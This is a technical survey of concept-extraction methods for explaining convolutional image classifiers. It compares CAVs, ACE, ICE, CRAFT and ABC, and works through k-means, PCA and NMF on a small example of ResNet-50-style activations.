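# Fidelity and interpretability in concept extraction from convolutional network activations

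## Concepts as directions in a convolutional network

Concept extraction is a family of methods for explaining image classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each class from a photograph, and in doing so produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which people cannot interpret by looking at them. Concept extraction re-expresses these activations as a small set of directions, called concepts. People can then look at the images in which each concept is strongest and try to name it, for example as stripes, a dog's snout or a patch of sky. Standard techniques for finding these directions include k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), and they find different ones. Some sets of concepts preserve nearly all the information needed for the network's predictions, and some are easy for people to recognise, but it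 is hard to find a set with both properties.

### From pixels to activations

A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters over an image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every location, and the results form a grid called a feature map, or channel. Most networks then apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Later layers repeat the procedure on the feature maps of earlier layers.

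Many of the experiments on concepts use ResNet-50, a 50-layer network introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). It takes a 224×224-pixel crop and processes it in four stages, which software libraries call layer1 to layer4. Their outputs are grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7 positions, with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. Each stage consists of blocks that add their input to their output and then apply a ReLU, so the final 7×7×2,048 activations contain no negative numbers, as NMF requires.

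Two simple steps remain. Global average pooling replaces each channel by its mean over the 49 positions, which leaves 2,048 numbers per image. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of them for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the photo collection used for training. Each sum is a logit, the raw score of a class before a final function (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Write $a_p$ for the 2,048 numbers at position $p$, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ for the weights and bias of class $c$. The head $g$, meaning everything after the chosen layer, is then

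$$g_c(A) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} a_p \cdot w_c + b_c .$$

At this layer the head is linear, which makes it much easier to analyse than the head of any earlier layer.

The formula treats each position as a vector. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, justify this by noting that the network applies the same filters everywhere, so the vectors at two positions describe two parts of the image in the same way. Two positions that each cover a dog's ear should have similar vectors even if the ears lie in opposite corners of two different photographs. One can therefore stack the vectors from many images into an activation matrix $A$, with one row per position and one column per channel. A hundred images give 4,900 rows and 2,048 columns. In some methods, each row represents a whole image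 or an image region instead.

### Why not read the channels one by one?

An obvious way to interpret $A$ is to find the images that most excite each channel, or column, and name the channel after them. This sometimes works. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) shows that the strongest responses of channel 1721 in layer4 of a ResNet-50 are consistently to dog faces.

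A single channel often responds to unrelated things, and researchers call such channels polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a unit of the image classifier InceptionV1 that seems to respond to a mix of dog noses and metal poles. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflower. To check whether the two might share a subtle visual feature, they recorded how much every channel of the preceding layer contributed to channel 1660 for each class. They then compared the two records by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.47, just under the 0.5 cut-off below which they call a channel polysemantic.

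The cut-off is a judgement call, but a further experiment supports classifying these channels as polysemantic. Hesse and colleagues split each polysemantic channel of that layer in two by sorting its incoming connections. On images of the first class, the first new channel reached on average 114% of the original activation and the second −9%. On images of the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%, which suggests that the original channels were mostly adding up two separable signals.

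There are two common explanations for why individual channels often do not encode single concepts. Nothing in particular makes a network align its concepts with its channels, so a concept may lie along a combination of many channels. A network may also encode more concepts than it has channels through superposition, in which concepts that rarely occur together, such as a beak and a car mirror, overlap. Either way, the natural unit for a concept is a direction in activation space, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) adopts this view. It is a working assumption, though dimensionality reduction often finds directions that encode a single feature where individual channels do not.

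Gupta and Kumar also report that polysemantic channels are more common in layer4 than in layer3. This would be a problem because most concept extraction takes place in layer4, but the comparison deserves little weight. One of the three factors in their index measures how well a channel's top images cluster compared with randomly rotated data. Rotation preserves the distances between data points, so the rotated data is a poor baseline for clustering.

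### The concept activation vector

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), a direction learned from examples to represent a concept. To find a CAV for stripes, an analyst gathers pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier, typically a support vector machine (SVM), to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its decision boundary is a flat surface, $v \cdot a + b = 0$, where $a$ is an activation vector. The CAV is the vector $v$, which is perpendicular to that surface and points towards the striped side. Moving an activation along $v$ makes it more like the activations of striped pictures.

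How well the classifier separates the sets indicates whether the layer encodes the concept. Sorting other images by their similarity to the vector provides a further check and can reveal uncomfortable associations. For example, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes.

The original CAV method flattens the whole layer, so for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 a CAV has 7×7×2,048 = 100,352 entries, with a separate weight for each channel at each position. The CAV can therefore depend on where in the image the concept tends to appear. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) documents this spatial dependence and also reports that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers and that a CAV can be entangled with related concepts. Methods that treat each position as its own row use vectors of 2,048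 entries, which do not encode location.

#### What the examples cost

Each concept seems to need relatively few labelled images. Kim and colleagues used only 30 images from a search engine in some experiments. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that concepts in Broden, a widely used collection of annotated images, have about 50 examples on average. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least 60, slightly more than the average Broden concept has.

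The larger drawback is that somebody has to think of every concept in advance. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, object that annotation is expensive and subjective, and that any fixed vocabulary may miss important parts of what the model computes. If a classifier relies on snow to recognise sled dogs and nobody collects pictures of snow, no CAV will reveal that reliance.

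#### How much the vector depends on the random pictures

The choice of random images affects the result. Training with random images in place of the concept images also produces a CAV, but a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore typically repeat the training 500 times with different random sets and test whether the results are consistent.

Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the effect of changing the random images. They kept 60 images of each Broden concept fixed, drew 30 different sets of 60 random ImageNet images, and compared the resulting vectors. For ResNet-50, the SVM vectors had a pairwise cosine similarity of 0.40, averaged over concepts and layers. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions have a similarity near zero, so 0.40 is well above chance, but it corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees between two vectors meant to represent the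 same concept. Some of the variation comes from randomness in the SVM's training procedure.

Their alternative, FastCAV, trains no classifier. It takes the mean activation of the concept images, subtracts the mean activation of the concept and random images together, and scales the result to length one. The similarity between runs rose to 0.82, and the accuracy at separating concept images from random ones was about the same (0.89 against 0.87). Computation was on average 46 times faster across the networks tested. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the FastCAV vector points in the same direction as the difference between the concept mean and the random mean.

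The difference of means can also recover a concept's direction when noise makes a classifier's vector point elsewhere. Suppose one channel carries the concept plus some noise, and a second channel carries only the same noise. A good classifier detects the concept by subtracting the second channel from the first to cancel the noise, so its vector is proportional to (1, −1), although the concept itself lies along (1, 0). The difference of means recovers (1, 0). *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites experiments in which vectors of this kind captured a concept's direction better than classifier-based ones when noise was present. Recent methods such as *ConEx* (2026) use the difference of means for its robustness.

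Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. They confirmed this on ResNet-50 and several other networks with $N$ between 10 and 300. To get a stable vector, they recommend using the difference of means with as many random examples as is practical. However, the TCAV score, a measure of a concept's importance computed from the CAV, can keep fluctuating after the vector has stabilized, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV*.

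More sampling also has limits that the $1/N$ rule can obscure. For the difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues derive the expected vector and its covariance. With $\mu$ for the mean activation, $\Sigma$ for the covariance and $n$ for the number of images, and subscripts $C$ for concept and $R$ for random,

$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_C - \mu_R, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_R}{n_R}.$$

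Adding random images shrinks only the last term. Shrinking the term for the concept images requires labelling more of them, and Wenkmann and Garreau's result doesn't cover this term because they hold the concept set fixed. More fundamentally, $\mu_R$ is part of the expected vector, so the direction being estimated depends on where the comparison images come from. Images from ImageNet give a different direction from images of other concepts, which *ConEx* uses, and larger samples won't remove the difference. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of comparison set "rather arbitrary", which seems fair.

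### Letting the activations supply the directions

Unsupervised concept extraction reverses the order of work. The analyst collects activations first, usually from images of a single class, looks for directions that recur in them, and only then asks what the directions mean. There are no concept labels and no random comparison set. Ghorbani and colleagues' ACE method (2019) did this by clustering the activations of image segments. Zhang and colleagues observed that clustering is one way of factorising a matrix, and that other factorisations might do better. All of them approximate the activation matrix by a product of two smaller ones:

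$$A \approx U V^{\top}.$$

With $k$ concepts, $V$ has one row per channel and $k$ columns, each of which is a CAV. Each row of $U$ corresponds to a row of $A$ and contains the concept scores, which measure how strongly each concept is present in that row. For the hundred images above and $k = 20$, $A$ holds about 10 million numbers, while $U$ and $V$ together hold about 139,000.

The analyst gives up any guarantee of meaning, since a column of $V$ may correspond to nothing that people have a word for, whereas a supervised CAV for stripes at least began with pictures of stripes. In exchange, the analyst can reverse the factorisation by multiplying $U$ by $V^{\top}$, then feed the rebuilt activations to the head $g$ and check whether the network's output stays the same. This reversibility was Zhang and colleagues' main reason for moving from clusters of segments to factorisation.

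### Fidelity, interpretability and faithfulness

Zhang and colleagues judge a set of concepts by two requirements, interpretability and fidelity, which they take from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). That paper introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the classifier near that input. Interpretability requires that the simple model's features be meaningful to people, and fidelity requires that its predictions be similar to the classifier's.

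Fidelity and interpretability are each easy to achieve alone. Treating every channel as its own concept ($k = 2{,}048$) gives perfect fidelity but explains nothing, because unrelated things such as clocks and cauliflower are still mixed together within a channel. Keeping only two or three vivid concepts per class makes the explanation easier to understand but discards much of what distinguishes that class from similar ones. Even with $k$ fixed, any constraint that might make concepts easier to interpret, such as forbidding negative numbers, rules out some more accurate approximations.

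Zhang and colleagues say that raising either fidelity or interpretability can lower the other, whereas Kumar and Ahuja say that simplification inevitably reduces fidelity. The weaker claim is safer because some information in the activations has no effect on the predictions, and dropping it does not reduce fidelity.

That point also separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. Reconstruction error is the distance between $A$ and $UV^{\top}$. Output fidelity is how closely $g(UV^{\top})$ matches $g(A)$, for instance how often the top class stays the same. At the last layer of ResNet-50 the link between them is explicit. If $r_p$ is the part of the activation at position $p$ that the concepts fail to rebuild, the logit of class $c$ is off by

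$$\frac{1}{49}\sum_{p=1}^{49} r_p \cdot w_c .$$

A large error doesn't change the logit if it is perpendicular to $w_c$ or cancels out over the 49 positions. The 1,000 class weight vectors span at most 1,000 of the 2,048 dimensions, so the pooled activations can change in at least 1,048 dimensions without affecting any class. However, a small error along $w_c$ can flip a close decision. Minimising reconstruction error is therefore related to preserving the predictions, but doesn't optimise for it directly.

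Faithfulness further requires that the explanation reflect what the network computes. Kumar and Ahuja argue that output fidelity, measured by rebuilding the activations, is not enough to show this. A user typically sees the concepts, their scores, and a number for each concept's importance. The fidelity test uses only the concepts and scores to reconstruct all 2,048 channels, then passes them to the original head, which computes the output. Replacing the importance numbers with random ones would therefore make the explanation wrong without changing the measured fidelity. Kumar and Ahuja instead want a surrogate, a function that computes the network's output from the explanation alone and is simple enough for a person to follow.

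Their proposal is also limited, because they count an explanation as completely faithful if its surrogate reproduces the network's output for every input, even though two different computations can agree on every output. Matching outputs is evidence of faithfulness, and the evidence is stronger when the surrogate uses only what the user sees, but researchers still have to infer faithfulness.

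## Choosing the layer and the image regions

Before factorising $A$, the analyst has to choose which images, image regions and layer to build it from. Because concepts can come only from patterns in $A$, these choices limit what the factorisation can find. They can also introduce artefacts, which will probably become concepts if they appear often enough.

### Segments

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the ACE method, which starts with 50 training images of one class. ACE uses the SLIC algorithm to divide each image into segments of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It runs SLIC three times per image, for 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, object parts and textures, which gives about 7,250 segments in total. ACE fills the area around each segment with grey, stretches the result to the network's input size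 without preserving its proportions, and records the activations at one layer. Each segment supplies one row of $A$.

K-means then sorts the rows into 25 clusters, and ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each cluster's centre. This leaves at most 1,000 segments and discards at least 86%. ACE also drops rare clusters. A cluster stays if its segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter and outnumber the images, or if there are more than twice as many segments as images. ACE must count the segments before trimming each cluster to 40, because otherwise no cluster could outnumber the 50 images. These rules keep asphalt, which appears in almost every picture of a police van, and remove a patch of grass that appears in only one.

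Clustering and filtering the segments makes the concepts tidier but reduces fidelity. Zhang and colleagues object that it loses the information in the unused segments and in the distance between each remaining segment and its cluster centre. Even after filtering, Ghorbani and colleagues found a few incoherent concepts, though never among a class's five most important, and some near-duplicates, such as wavy, calm and shiny sea.

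Padding and stretching distort the segments that remain. The grey padding matches the zero value of Inception-V3, the ImageNet classifier in the ACE experiments, but the input still has a sharp outline on a blank background, which is rare in natural photographs. Stretching also erases size. That can help with everyday photographs, as when ACE grouped two car windows together although one was twice as big as the other. In factory inspection it is a serious flaw, because a hole may be normal at one size and a defect at another, as Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023) point out in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*. They add that SLIC cuts along edges, so a segment loses the context on the other side. SPACE instead cuts images into a grid of squares and ranks them with Grad-CAM, a heatmap of the regions that matter for a class score. It then fills the input with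 copies of each selected square at its original scale, which preserves size but turns one hole into a grid of identical holes.

A synthetic test gives some idea of what segmentation can miss. Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe (2022), in *ECLAD*, trained a ResNet-34 to distinguish images containing the letter A from images containing the letter B, with a plus sign in every image as a distraction. In a single run, ACE found concepts for the B and the plus sign but none for the A, and it returned several concepts that were patches of background. Over 20 random seeds and several networks, however, ACE's relevant concepts lay about as close to the true features as those of ECLAD, the method the test was meant to support. ACE did best where features had clear boundaries, so segmentation seems to be a problem mainly where boundaries are unclear.

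### Every position of the feature map

Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE (invertible concept-based explanations), passes each whole image through the network once and fills $A$ with one row per position, keeping every row. It does not segment the images, so it has no segments to pad or stretch.

However, this choice makes the rows harder to link to parts of the image. Each of the 49 positions corresponds to a cell of 32×32 pixels, but its activations also depend on pixels well outside that cell. To display a concept, ICE picks the images with the highest average concept score and highlights the positions where the score is above half of its range. The highlighted region can therefore be coarse and may differ from the region that caused the activation.

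ICE's rows don't encode location, so a different criticism of it appears to be mistaken. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) says that ICE treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as different concepts, which could happen if each row were a flattened feature map, as in the original CAV method.

### Random crops

CRAFT returns to pieces of images but cuts them out at random. It takes square crops and enlarges them to the input size, with no need for grey filling. Fel and colleagues argue that this is safer than masking because modern networks see many crops during training. CRAFT averages each crop's activations over all positions, so each crop becomes one row of $A$, and then applies NMF. For a new image with averaged activations $a$, it keeps $V$ fixed and finds the concept scores by solving

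$$\min_{u \ge 0} \lVert a - uV^{\top} \rVert_2^2 .$$

CRAFT selects images by the class the network predicts, whereas ACE selects them by their label. This brings the network's mistakes into the analysis. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a picture of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and CRAFT traced the prediction to concepts for dirt and ski pants, which are common in pictures of people shovelling. An analyst who looked only at correctly classified shovels could miss how much those concepts can contribute to errors.

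At the last layer of ResNet-50, averaging over positions doesn't change the prediction, since the head does the same. At earlier layers, the head takes the full grid as input, so the average no longer determines the output. Cropping causes distortions even at the last layer. Enlarging the crops changes the apparent size of objects, as it does with ACE's segments, and the concepts come from fragments although the analyst wants to explain predictions for whole images.

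Random crops also often cut through an object or contain only background, but it's hard to tell in advance which crops are irrelevant. CRAFT's concepts for "chain saw" include heads, jeans, vegetation and tree trunks as well as the engine and blade, and any of these could affect the prediction.

### Crops where the network is active

Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, try to avoid irrelevant crops by using the activations to decide where to cut. Their method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), takes 500 images per class and computes their feature maps at the last convolutional layer. It then proceeds as follows:

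1. Group similar feature maps within each image and average each group, which leaves three to eight maps per image.
2. Apply SLIC to each averaged map at three resolutions, and mark the top 5% of the map's values as active.
3. Choose the segment that covers the most active area while including little inactive area, and crop the photograph to the rectangle around it.
4. Run each crop through the convolutional layers at its original size and shape, average the activations over positions, and apply NMF.

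ABC also chooses $k$ automatically, which matters because changing $k$ in NMF can change every concept. It measures a concept's coherence by the average cosine similarity between its 50 strongest crops, and picks the $k$ with the highest average coherence. It then deletes concepts with a coherence below 0.5 and can merge pairs whose CAVs have a similarity above 0.85. This reduced the number of concepts per class from between 7 and 20 to between 4 and 12. Bianchi and colleagues set both thresholds by inspecting the results.

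The crops avoid padding and stretching, but Bianchi and colleagues overstate what ABC does when they say it ignores areas the network doesn't use. A channel's contribution to a logit is its activation times its weight, but ABC uses only the activation. A channel could respond strongly to sky and have a weight near zero for the class. Grad-CAM, which SPACE uses, at least takes the class score into account. The 5% rule also marks part of every map as active, however weak the map is.

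Selecting concepts for coherence favours interpretability without checking fidelity. If the network relies on an incoherent concept, deleting it makes the explanation easier to interpret but less complete. ABC also replaces the columns of $V$ with difference-of-means CAVs, computed against 500 random images, so the final concepts no longer come with a reconstruction $UV^{\top}$ and again depend on a random comparison set. People matched images to ABC's concepts more accurately than to CRAFT's, but Bianchi and colleagues suggest this was partly because ABC had fewer overlapping concepts, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of better crops.

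### Which layer to use

Ghorbani and colleagues chose a late but not final layer of Inception-V3 as a compromise, because earlier layers were better at matching textures and colours and later ones at matching objects. Zhang and colleagues prefer the last convolutional layer because its linear head gives a concept the same weight in every image. At an earlier layer the weight can vary from image to image, so the analyst has to use an average.

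Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) compared layers in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* by applying k-means, PCA and NMF to the output of each of ResNet-50's four stages. They used 16,000 images for each of 10 ImageNet classes. These were probably crops, since ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class. They measured reconstruction error, how few concepts each row of activations needed, whether the concepts stayed the same when refitted on different data, and how closely the reconstructed activations resembled real ones. The results generally favoured the last stage, where estimates of concept importance were also more faithful.

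Two other comparisons also favour deeper layers. *TraNCE* (2025) reports that its measure of faithfulness was highest at the deepest convolutional layer and fell at shallower ones. Raising the number of concepts from 8 to 32 helped only marginally. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders (small networks that rebuild activations from a few active units) trained on each stage of ResNet-50. Units from layer4 best matched the concepts of a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts concepts and then uses them to predict the class. Units from layer1 and layer2 mostly captured edges, colours and textures. This comparison may be unfair to the early layers, because it averaged each stage's output over all positions. In layer1, averaging merges 3,136 positions into one vector and loses most local detail.

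### Splitting merged concepts

These measurements can hide a drawback of the last layer. Fel and colleagues explain in *CRAFT* that the final layers must make the classes linearly separable, so the activations of images from the same class progressively merge. Distinct concepts can blend as this happens. The merging may also be one reason the last layer scores well, because when the activations of a class are close together, a few directions can rebuild most of them, whether or not those directions correspond to separate things that a person could name.

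CRAFT's remedy is to go back to an earlier layer, but only for the concepts that people find hard to understand:

1. Factorise the activations of a class's crops at a late layer, giving $U$ and $V$.
2. Pick an unclear concept $j$ and find the 90th percentile of column $j$ of $U$.
3. Keep the crops above it, which are the 10% in which the concept is strongest.
4. Compute the activations of these crops at an earlier layer and apply NMF to them.
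5. Treat the new directions as sub-concepts of $j$, and repeat if one of them is still unclear.

In small experiments, people found the sub-concepts somewhat more coherent than the original concepts, although the improvement was not statistically significant for machine-learning experts on one of the two tasks. The 10% cut-off is crude. If a concept appears in only 2% of the crops, most of the selected crops won't contain it, and if it appears in half of all crops, the analysis leaves out most of its examples.

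The sub-concepts also don't add up to the original concept. They come from a separate factorisation in a different activation space, so no formula divides concept $j$'s score, or its contribution to the logit, among them. Recursion can make a concept easier to interpret, but it doesn't improve the reconstruction at the late layer.

ECLAD uses several layers instead of choosing one. It enlarges their feature maps to the size of the image and joins them, so each pixel has one long vector of activations from early and late layers. However, no single head $g$ takes these joined vectors as input, which makes output fidelity harder to test.

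### One class or all classes

*FACE* (2025) notes that concept extraction typically uses images from a single class. Zhang and colleagues, for example, fitted separate concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This keeps each explanation short, but with 10 concepts per class it produces 10,000 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A wheel may appear as one concept for ambulances and another for police vans, and the analyst must compare them to find out whether the network represents them in the same way. Concepts fitted on ambulances also can't be expected to reconstruct images of other vehicles well, which limits their use in explaining why the network favored one class over another.

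Using one class can also hide what its images have in common. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean activation of class $c$ and $\mu$ the mean over all classes. At the last layer of ResNet-50, the average logit of the class on its own images is

$$\mu_c \cdot w_c + b_c = \mu \cdot w_c + (\mu_c - \mu)\cdot w_c + b_c .$$

The term $(\mu_c - \mu)\cdot w_c$ comes from what sets the class apart. PCA finds directions in which the data vary around their mean. If it is run only on images of class $c$, it first subtracts $\mu_c$, so no direction has to represent $\mu_c - \mu$. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which PCA may miss if it appears in every dog picture. When the images come from all classes, heads appear in only some of them, so PCA can find this feature. K-means and NMF don't subtract the mean, so they are less prone to this problem.

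PCA requires concepts to be perpendicular, which suits a single class poorly, but Fel and colleagues also suggest that this might be useful when studying all classes at once. Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) provide a limited test in *Beyond Heatmaps*, where they fitted shared concepts for two-class tasks, such as distinguishing ambulances from recreational vehicles, with three networks. PCA's instability scores, where lower is better, were still 0.28 to 0.39, against 0.07 to 0.14 for NMF. Sharing concepts between two classes therefore didn't make PCA stable, though the result may not carry over to 1,000 classes.

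Shared concepts make it possible to see which patterns several classes have in common, but the choice of $k$ can work against this. Hossain and colleagues try values from 6 to 16 and maximise

$$\mathrm{Score}(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} D_i - P_k .$$

Here $D_i$ is the share of concept $i$'s strongest patches that come from its most common class, and $P_k$ is a penalty for covering the classes unevenly. With two equally common classes, a wheel concept that applies to both has a $D_i$ of about 0.5, while a concept found only in ambulances has a $D_i$ of 1. The score favours values of $k$ that give class-specific concepts, even though the factorisation is shared. Like ABC's coherence criterion, it doesn't measure how well the concepts preserve the network's predictions.

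## K-means, PCA and NMF as ways to factorise activations

After filling $A$, the analyst has to split it into concept scores $U$ and concept vectors $V$. In the same work that compared the layers of ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues showed that ACE, ICE and CRAFT all solve one problem at this step:

$$\min_{U,V}\ \lVert A - UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2 .$$

This is the squared reconstruction error, the sum of the squared entries of $A - UV^{\top}$. The methods differ in what they allow $U$ and $V$ to be:

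- K-means (ACE) allows one concept per row. Each row of $U$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.
- PCA requires the columns of $V$ to have length one and to be perpendicular to each other, so $V^{\top}V = I$.
- NMF (ICE and CRAFT) forbids negative entries in both $U$ and $V$.

*Generalized Low Rank Models* (Udell, Horn and colleagues, 2014) placed k-means, PCA and NMF in a common framework for tables of data. Fel and colleagues later applied this view to concept extraction, which lets researchers compare the three methods with the same measurements.

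The constraints matter more than they might seem to. Without them, any solution could be turned into infinitely many others, because for every invertible $k \times k$ matrix $Q$,

$$UV^{\top} = (UQ)(Q^{-1}V^{\top}).$$

The right-hand side has different concepts and scores but rebuilds exactly the same activations. Reconstruction error therefore can't determine which directions are the concepts. That depends on the constraint, and each constraint amounts to an assumption about what a concept is.

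A small example makes the assumptions visible. It puts numbers on a diagram by Zhang and colleagues, who plotted the concepts "eyes" and "mouth" as two axes. Suppose a layer has three channels. The first responds to eyes, the second to mouths, and the third to both, so an eye is $e = (1,0,1)$ and a mouth is $m = (0,1,1)$. Four images have the activations

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2&0&2\\ 0&2&2\\ 1&1&2\\ 2&2&4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2e\\ 2m\\ e+m\\ 2e+2m \end{pmatrix}.$$

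The first image contains only eyes and the second only a mouth. The other two contain both, weakly in the third and strongly in the fourth. The squares of the entries add up to 8 + 8 + 6 + 24 = 46, which is the error of an explanation with no concepts. The analyst sees only $A$ and asks each method for $k = 2$ concepts.

### K-means

K-means searches for groups of similar rows:

1. Pick $k$ starting points, called centroids, for instance $k$ rows of $A$.
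2. Assign each row to the nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the rows assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

K-means approximates the activations $A$ as $UV^{\top}$, where $U$ holds the cluster assignments and the columns of $V$ are the centroids. *k-Means Clustering Is Matrix Factorization* (Bauckhage, 2015) proves that this is strictly a matrix factorisation problem. For any assignment, the best centroids are the group averages, $V^{\top} = (U^{\top}U)^{-1}U^{\top}A$, so the only unknown is which group each row belongs to.

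Neither step can increase the error, so the procedure always stops, but it may not find the best grouping. If it starts from images 3 and 4 in the example, images 1 and 2 both join image 3, because they are closer to it. This group's average is $(1,1,2)$, and image 4 stays alone at $(2,2,4)$. Images 1 and 2 differ from their centroid by $(1,-1,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$, a squared error of 2 each. The centroids reproduce images 3 and 4 exactly, so the total error is 4 out of 46, the lowest for any split of the four images into two groups. If the procedure starts from images 2 and 3 instead, it leaves image 2 alone, groups the other three, and stops with an error of 5.33. Analysts therefore run k-means from several starting points and keep the run with the lowest error.

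Even the best run describes these images poorly. Its two centroids point in the same direction, since $(2,2,4)$ is twice $(1,1,2)$, and neither separates eyes from mouths. The two concepts distinguish only a weak face from a strong one. Zhang and colleagues warned that clustering could produce such near-duplicates because it groups points by distance, not direction.

To score a new image, the analyst finds the nearest centroid and gives that concept a 1 and all others a 0. A concept under k-means is therefore a typical activation, near which many rows lie, and it describes everything the network detects in a row at once. A row with two features has to go to one group or the other, unless the combination has its own group. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 1,023 combinations in which at least one is present.

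Fel and colleagues see an advantage in rebuilding every row as a centroid, arguing that this keeps the rebuilt activations within the range of real ones. This is roughly true when clusters are tight, but it can fail when they are loose. For example, averaging an image with only eyes and an image with only a mouth gives $(1,1,2)$, which represents a weak face even if no image shows one. Even then, averages of non-negative rows are never negative, which matters when the next step is to feed them to the head $g$.

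How much the restriction hurts performance depends on the network. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) compared the three methods in a 3D object classifier and chose k-means, which reached 99.36% accuracy with 20 concepts, compared with 99.39% for PCA.

### PCA

PCA looks for the directions along which the rows differ most:

1. Compute the average row $\mu$ and subtract it from every row of $A$.
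2. Compute the covariance between every pair of channels.
3. Find the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each, which measures how much the data vary along it.
4. Keep the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of $V$.

An image's score on a concept is the length of its projection onto the concept's direction, $u = (a - \mu)V$. The reconstructed activations are $uV^{\top} + \mu$.

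#### The Eckart-Young theorem

Without the subtraction in step 1, the same procedure gives the truncated singular value decomposition (SVD). By the Eckart-Young theorem, no other product of two matrices with $k$ columns each comes closer to $A$ in squared error. The remaining error is the sum of the omitted eigenvalues of $A^{\top}A$. K-means and NMF also produce products of this form, so neither can have a lower error than the SVD on the rows used for fitting. In measurements on real networks, PCA has the lowest error, followed closely by NMF, and k-means has the highest. PCA also needs no starting point, because its best solution can be computed directly.

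For the four images,

$$A^{\top}A = \begin{pmatrix} 9&5&14\\ 5&9&14\\ 14&14&28 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $(1,1,2)$ gives $(42,42,84)$, which is 42 times the same vector. Multiplying it by $(1,-1,0)$ gives $(4,-4,0)$, 4 times the same vector. The eigenvalues are therefore 42, 4 and 0, and they add up to 46. Two directions capture everything. Before scaling to length one, they rebuild the images as

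$$\begin{aligned}
(2,0,2) &= (1,1,2) + (1,-1,0),\\
(0,2,2) &= (1,1,2) - (1,-1,0),\\
(1,1,2) &= (1,1,2),\\
(2,2,4) &= 2\,(1,1,2).
\end{aligned}$$

The first direction is $e + m$, "eye plus mouth", and the second is $e - m$, "eye minus mouth". With the first direction alone, the error would be 4, the same as for k-means with two centroids.

#### What a principal direction means

The reconstruction is perfect, but "eye minus mouth" isn't something a person could point to in a photograph. Images with a high score show eyes without a mouth, images with a low score show a mouth without eyes, and a score of zero can mean that both are equally present or that neither is. The sign is also arbitrary, because $(-1,1,0)$ would work just as well. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018), which applied NMF to the features of convolutional networks, avoids PCA because positive and negative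 contributions cancel.

PCA could not have returned $e$ and $m$, because the angle between them is 60 degrees and principal directions must be perpendicular. The problem is not specific to this example. When all activations are non-negative, the first direction of the SVD can always be chosen without negative entries. If all its entries are positive, as they are here, every later direction must mix positive and negative entries to be perpendicular to the first. The SVD should therefore be expected to produce contrasts like "eye minus mouth" from the output of a ReLU layer, whatever the network has learned.

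The requirement $V^{\top}V = I$ also doesn't determine the directions by itself. Rotating the columns of $V$ within the space they span, and rotating the scores to match, leaves the error unchanged. PCA chooses one rotation by ranking directions by variance, but one can choose a different rotation afterwards. *SCoCCA* (2026) describes one option, Varimax, which tries to concentrate each concept in a few large entries to make it easier to read. The rotated directions are still perpendicular, so Varimax couldn't find the eye and the mouth here either.

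#### The effect of centring

Fel and colleagues' formula for PCA does not subtract the average row, but the usual software does. *ConSim* (2025) accordingly defines the PCA scores as $(A-\mu)V$. Subtracting the average row affects what the scores mean and how fair a comparison is.

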